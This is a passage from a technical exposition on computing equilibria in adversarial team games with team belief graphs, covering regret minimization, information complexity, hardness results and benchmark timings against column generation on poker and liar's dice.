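$$\omega(0,0,g)=x[\{00\},g]+x[\{00,10\},g].$$

These equations supply the constraints on $\Omega_A$ that the earlier linear program for this game left unstated. The secret coin corresponds to $x[T]=x[L]=\tfrac12$.

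#### The linear program for two teams

If the opponents are also a team, B, they have a graph of their own. Suppose A's strategy is fixed. B's coordinator can find the best reply by working backwards from the final positions. For each belief $s$ of B, let $v_s$ stand for the payoff to which B can hold A from that point on, weighted by the probabilities that chance and A contribute. Team A's program is then

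$$\begin{aligned}
\text{maximize}\quad & v_{\text{start}}\\
\text{subject to}\quad & v_s\;\le\sum_{s'\text{ after } sa}v_{s'} &&\text{for every belief } s \text{ of B and prescription } a,\\
& v_{\{z\}}=u(z)\,c(z)\,\omega[z] &&\text{for every final position } z,\\
& \omega \text{ comes from a flow through A's graph.}
\end{aligned}$$

Here $u(z)$ is A's payoff and $c(z)$ the probability of the chance moves, as before. The program no longer needs a constraint for each of B's joint plans. Its size is proportional to the size of the two graphs.

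### Regret minimization

In practice, researchers usually find the equilibrium by letting the two coordinators play against each other many times and adjust. A player's regret after $T$ rounds is the amount by which the best fixed strategy, chosen in hindsight, would have beaten the strategies the player actually used:

$$R^T=\max_x\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(u^t(x)-u^t(x^t)\bigr),$$

where $x^t$ is the player's strategy in round $t$ and $u^t$ gives the payoff of each strategy against what the opponent did in that round. A regret minimizer is a rule for choosing strategies that makes the average regret $R^T/T$ shrink towards zero, whatever the opponent does. One such rule is regret matching. For each action, the player keeps a running total of how much more it would have earned than the player's actual choices, then plays the actions in proportion to the positive totals. If betting is 3 chips ahead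 and checking is 1 chip ahead, the player bets with probability 3/4.

If both teams minimize regret, their average strategies approach an equilibrium. The amounts the two teams could gain by switching from these averages to best responses sum to exactly $(R_A^T+R_B^T)/T$.

Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007, runs a separate rule of this kind at every decision point. Many of the strongest poker programs have used it. On a team's graph, each round of CFR goes through the arrows once forwards to compute probabilities and once backwards to compute payoffs. Carminati and colleagues prove that this produces exactly the same sequence of strategies as CFR on the full belief game, with a fraction of the computation, because the copies of a belief in the tree all have the same payoffs.

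Their guaranteed bound on the error after $T$ rounds is proportional to $1/\sqrt T$, so reducing the error tenfold could take a hundred times as many rounds. Modern variants usually converge much faster. In the largest three-player game of liar's dice tested, reducing the error tenfold took about four times as long.

Zhang and colleagues compared regret minimization with a commercial solver running Zhang and Sandholm's linear program. On that same game, the solver took 8 minutes 29 seconds and regret minimization took 1 minute 28 seconds. They say regret minimization is usually faster by two to three orders of magnitude, but their timings for the more accurate of their two targets show factors of roughly 3 to 50. The solver also computes a more precise answer.

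### Information complexity

The size of the graph depends mainly on how much each teammate knows that the others do not. Carminati and colleagues measure this with the information complexity $k$.

Take all the positions at one depth of the tree and group them by their links, this time without removing any positions that the team's plan has ruled out. Each group is a public state. In poker, a public state corresponds to one history of bets and face-up cards. At each position $h$ in the group, note the most recent information set of each teammate, and leave out any set that another one on the list already reveals. Call this list $L(h)$. Then

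$$k=\max_{\text{teams},\,P}\;\Bigl|\bigcup_{h\in P}L(h)\Bigr| ,$$

where $P$ ranges over the team's public states. If $k=1$, the teammates all have the same information and the coordinator of the original game already has perfect recall.

In the signalling game, the public state after an announcement of 0 contains the positions 00 and 10. Player 1 has two information sets there, one for each value the bit may have had, and Player 2 has one. No public state has more than three information sets, so $k=3$.

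If everyone sees all the actions and each of $n$ teammates privately holds one of $t$ possible hands, $k$ is at most $nt$. For two colluders, $k$ is $2\cdot12=24$ in 12-card Kuhn poker and $2\cdot4=8$ in liar's dice with four-sided dice.

#### The size of the graph

If $H$ is the set of positions in the original game and $b$ is the largest number of actions at any position, each team's graph has at most

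$$|H|\,(b+1)^{k+1}$$

arrows. To see why, consider one public state $P$. A deterministic plan either never reaches a given one of its (at most) $k$ information sets or chooses one of at most $b$ actions there, so there are at most $(b+1)^k$ combinations. Each combination settles which positions in $P$ are possible and what the team does at them, and accounts for at most $|P|(b+1)$ arrows. Adding up over all public states gives the bound, since every position belongs to exactly one of them.

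For a fixed $k$, the graph grows only polynomially with the size of the game, but the belief game may grow exponentially with the game's length even when $k$ is small. For a tree of depth $d$, the belief game can have at least $b^{2k(d-4)}$ positions.

If all teammates remember every action the team has taken, the number of actions hardly affects the bound. The algorithm can replace a choice among many actions with a series of yes-or-no choices, which leaves $k$ unchanged. The bound then becomes proportional to $3^k\,|H|\log|\mathcal A|$, where $\mathcal A$ is the set of all actions in the game. The factor $3^k$ is 6,561 for $k=8$ and about 280 billion for $k=24$. In Texas hold'em, each player can hold any of 1,326 pairs of cards, so with two teams of two, the rule for poker limits $k$ to 2,652. This limit is tiny compared with the number of positions, but $3^{2652}$ has more than 1,200 digits,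 so nobody could build the graph for the full game if its size came close to the bound.

#### What the coordinator may learn from its own plan

The two 2022 methods that preceded the graph always kept positions in the same public state together. The graph can separate them. Suppose links join position D to both C and E, but no link joins C to E. If the coordinator's earlier prescriptions have ruled out D, C and E are no longer connected, and step 3 puts them in different beliefs. The coordinator can then choose a prescription for each belief without considering every combination.

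Carminati and colleagues construct a family of games in which the graph's size is polynomial with the finer division but exponential with the coarser one. In one such game, with 16 possible chance moves at the start, the graph has about 1,000 arrows with the finer division and 30 million with the coarser. The finer division can never make the graph much larger.

### Why some exponential growth is unavoidable

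The factor $(b+1)^{k+1}$ combines two quantities, and one might hope to remove $b$ from it in every game. An algorithm could then take a time of the form $f(k)$ multiplied by a polynomial in $|H|$, where $f$ may grow as fast as it likes. Carminati and colleagues show that this is unlikely, using the problem of finding a $k$-clique, a group of $k$ points in a graph that are all joined to one another. They turn the problem into a game for two teammates with no opponent:

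1. Chance picks two numbers from 1 to $k$, possibly the same number twice, and shows one to each teammate.
2. Each teammate names a point of the graph, without knowing the other's number or answer.
3. If the numbers are the same, the teammates win by naming the same point. If the numbers differ, they win by naming two points that an edge joins.

If the graph contains a $k$-clique, the teammates can number its points beforehand and win every time. Conversely, a plan that always wins must give both teammates the same list of $k$ points, and every two points on the list must be joined, so the list is a $k$-clique.

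The game has only $2k$ information sets, so its information complexity is at most $2k$. An algorithm of the desired form for team games would give an algorithm of that form for finding $k$-cliques, and most theorists believe none exists. The game is hard because of the number of actions, since each teammate can name any point of the graph. The bound with $3^k$ does not apply because the second teammate never learns which point the first one named.

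A second result shows that the exponential dependence on $k$ is also necessary, assuming the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. Chu and Halpern's 3-SAT game, described earlier, has few actions at each turn. If the teammate who sees the variable moves first, $k$ equals the number of variables (for formulas with at least four). An algorithm whose running time grew more slowly than exponentially in $k$ would therefore solve 3-SAT faster than the hypothesis allows. With a bounded number of actions, the team belief graph takes time $2^{O(k)}$ multiplied by a polynomial, so only the constant in the exponent could be improved.

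The order of moves affects $k$ even when it doesn't change what the team can achieve. In the 3-SAT game, if the teammate who sees the clause moved first, $k$ would equal the number of clauses, which is usually larger. Carminati and colleagues suggest simplifying a game to reduce its $k$ before building the graph. They leave open how to extend the method to triangle-free games, which other algorithms already solve in polynomial time.

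### The comparison with column generation

Carminati and colleagues compared the graph with column generation on Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and liar's dice. The column generation program came from *Connecting Optimal Ex-Ante Collusion in Teams to Extensive-Form Correlation* by Farina and colleagues (2021), with refinements from *Optimal Correlated Equilibria in General-Sum Extensive-Form Games* (2022). Both methods ran on the same machine with 60 gigabytes of memory and a six-hour limit. Column generation could use four processor threads, while regret minimization used only one. Zhang and colleagues had already reported the solving times, and the 2026 paper adds the time needed to build the graph.

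The table covers games in which two players collude against a third. The times are for an accuracy of 0.0001 times the range of payoffs.

| Game | Positions | k | Building the graph | Solving on the graph | Column generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn, 6 cards | 3,001 | 12 | 1 s | 0.12 s | 0.14 s |
| Kuhn, 8 cards | 8,401 | 16 | 1 min 6 s | 32 s | 0.32 s |
| Kuhn, 12 cards | 33,001 | 24 | Out of memory | Out of memory | 1.39 s |
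| Leduc, 9 cards | 12,688 | 6 | 0.5 s | 0.05 s | 46 s |
| Leduc, 15 cards | 98,606 | 10 | 16 s | 5 s | 28 min 13 s |
| Leduc, 6 cards, up to 5 bets per round | 1,299,005 | 4 | 18 s | 25 s | over 6 h |
| Liar's dice, 3 faces | 27,622 | 6 | 0.8 s | 0.4 s | 11 s |
| Liar's dice, 4 faces | 524,225 | 8 | 1 min 3 s | 1 min 28 s | 3 h 19 min |

In liar's dice with four-sided dice, regret minimization on the graph took 1 minute 28 seconds and column generation took 3 hours 19 minutes. Even including the time to build the graph, the graph method was about 80 times faster. In 12-card Kuhn poker, which has only a sixteenth as many positions, the graph did not fit in memory, while column generation finished in 1.39 seconds.

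Information complexity explains the reversal. The colluders' graph has about 26 arrows per position in liar's dice, where $k=8$, and about 1,850 per position in eight-card Kuhn poker, where $k=16$. Going from six cards to eight multiplied the number of arrows by 46. If the growth continued at that rate, the graph for 12 cards would have more than 30 billion arrows.

Column generation doesn't list the possible beliefs, but it has to solve a difficult integer program for the joint best response, which grows with the number of the team's information sets. The colluders have 96 of these in 12-card Kuhn poker and 10,924 in four-sided liar's dice. The contrast between the two methods is clearest in Leduc poker with up to five bets per round. Longer betting adds positions and information sets but no private cards. The deck has only two ranks and suits don't matter, so $k$ stays at 4 in a game with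 1.3 million positions. The graph method solved the game in under a minute, while column generation did not finish in six hours.

The effect of $k$ also appears when only the teams change and the game tree stays the same. The tree for six-player liar's dice with two-sided dice has 524,225 positions no matter how the players are divided into teams.

| Teams | k | Solving on the graph |
|---|---|---|
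| 3 against 3 | 6 | 4 s |
| 4 against 2 | 8 | 11 s |
| 5 against 1 | 10 | 1 min 11 s |

In the first two rows, both teams have more than one player. The column generation program could handle only three players, so there is no direct comparison for these games. The results show that the graph can be used to solve games in which both sides have to coordinate, at least when the players have little private information.

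### Combining the two methods

Column generation and the graph representation fail on different games, so combining them is attractive. Zhang, An and Zeng (2024) built column generation on top of the graph representation in *DAG-Based Column Generation for Adversarial Team Games*. Carminati and colleagues still list an algorithm that uses the strengths of both as future work.

*Subgame Solving in Adversarial Team Games* borrows another technique from two-player poker for games too large to solve in advance. The team first computes a rough strategy, called a blueprint, on a simplified version of the game. During play, it uses the team belief graph and column generation to improve the strategy for the rest of the game, without expanding the whole graph. If the blueprint uses few joint plans, the procedure takes polynomial time apart from finding the joint best responses, which remains NP-hard.
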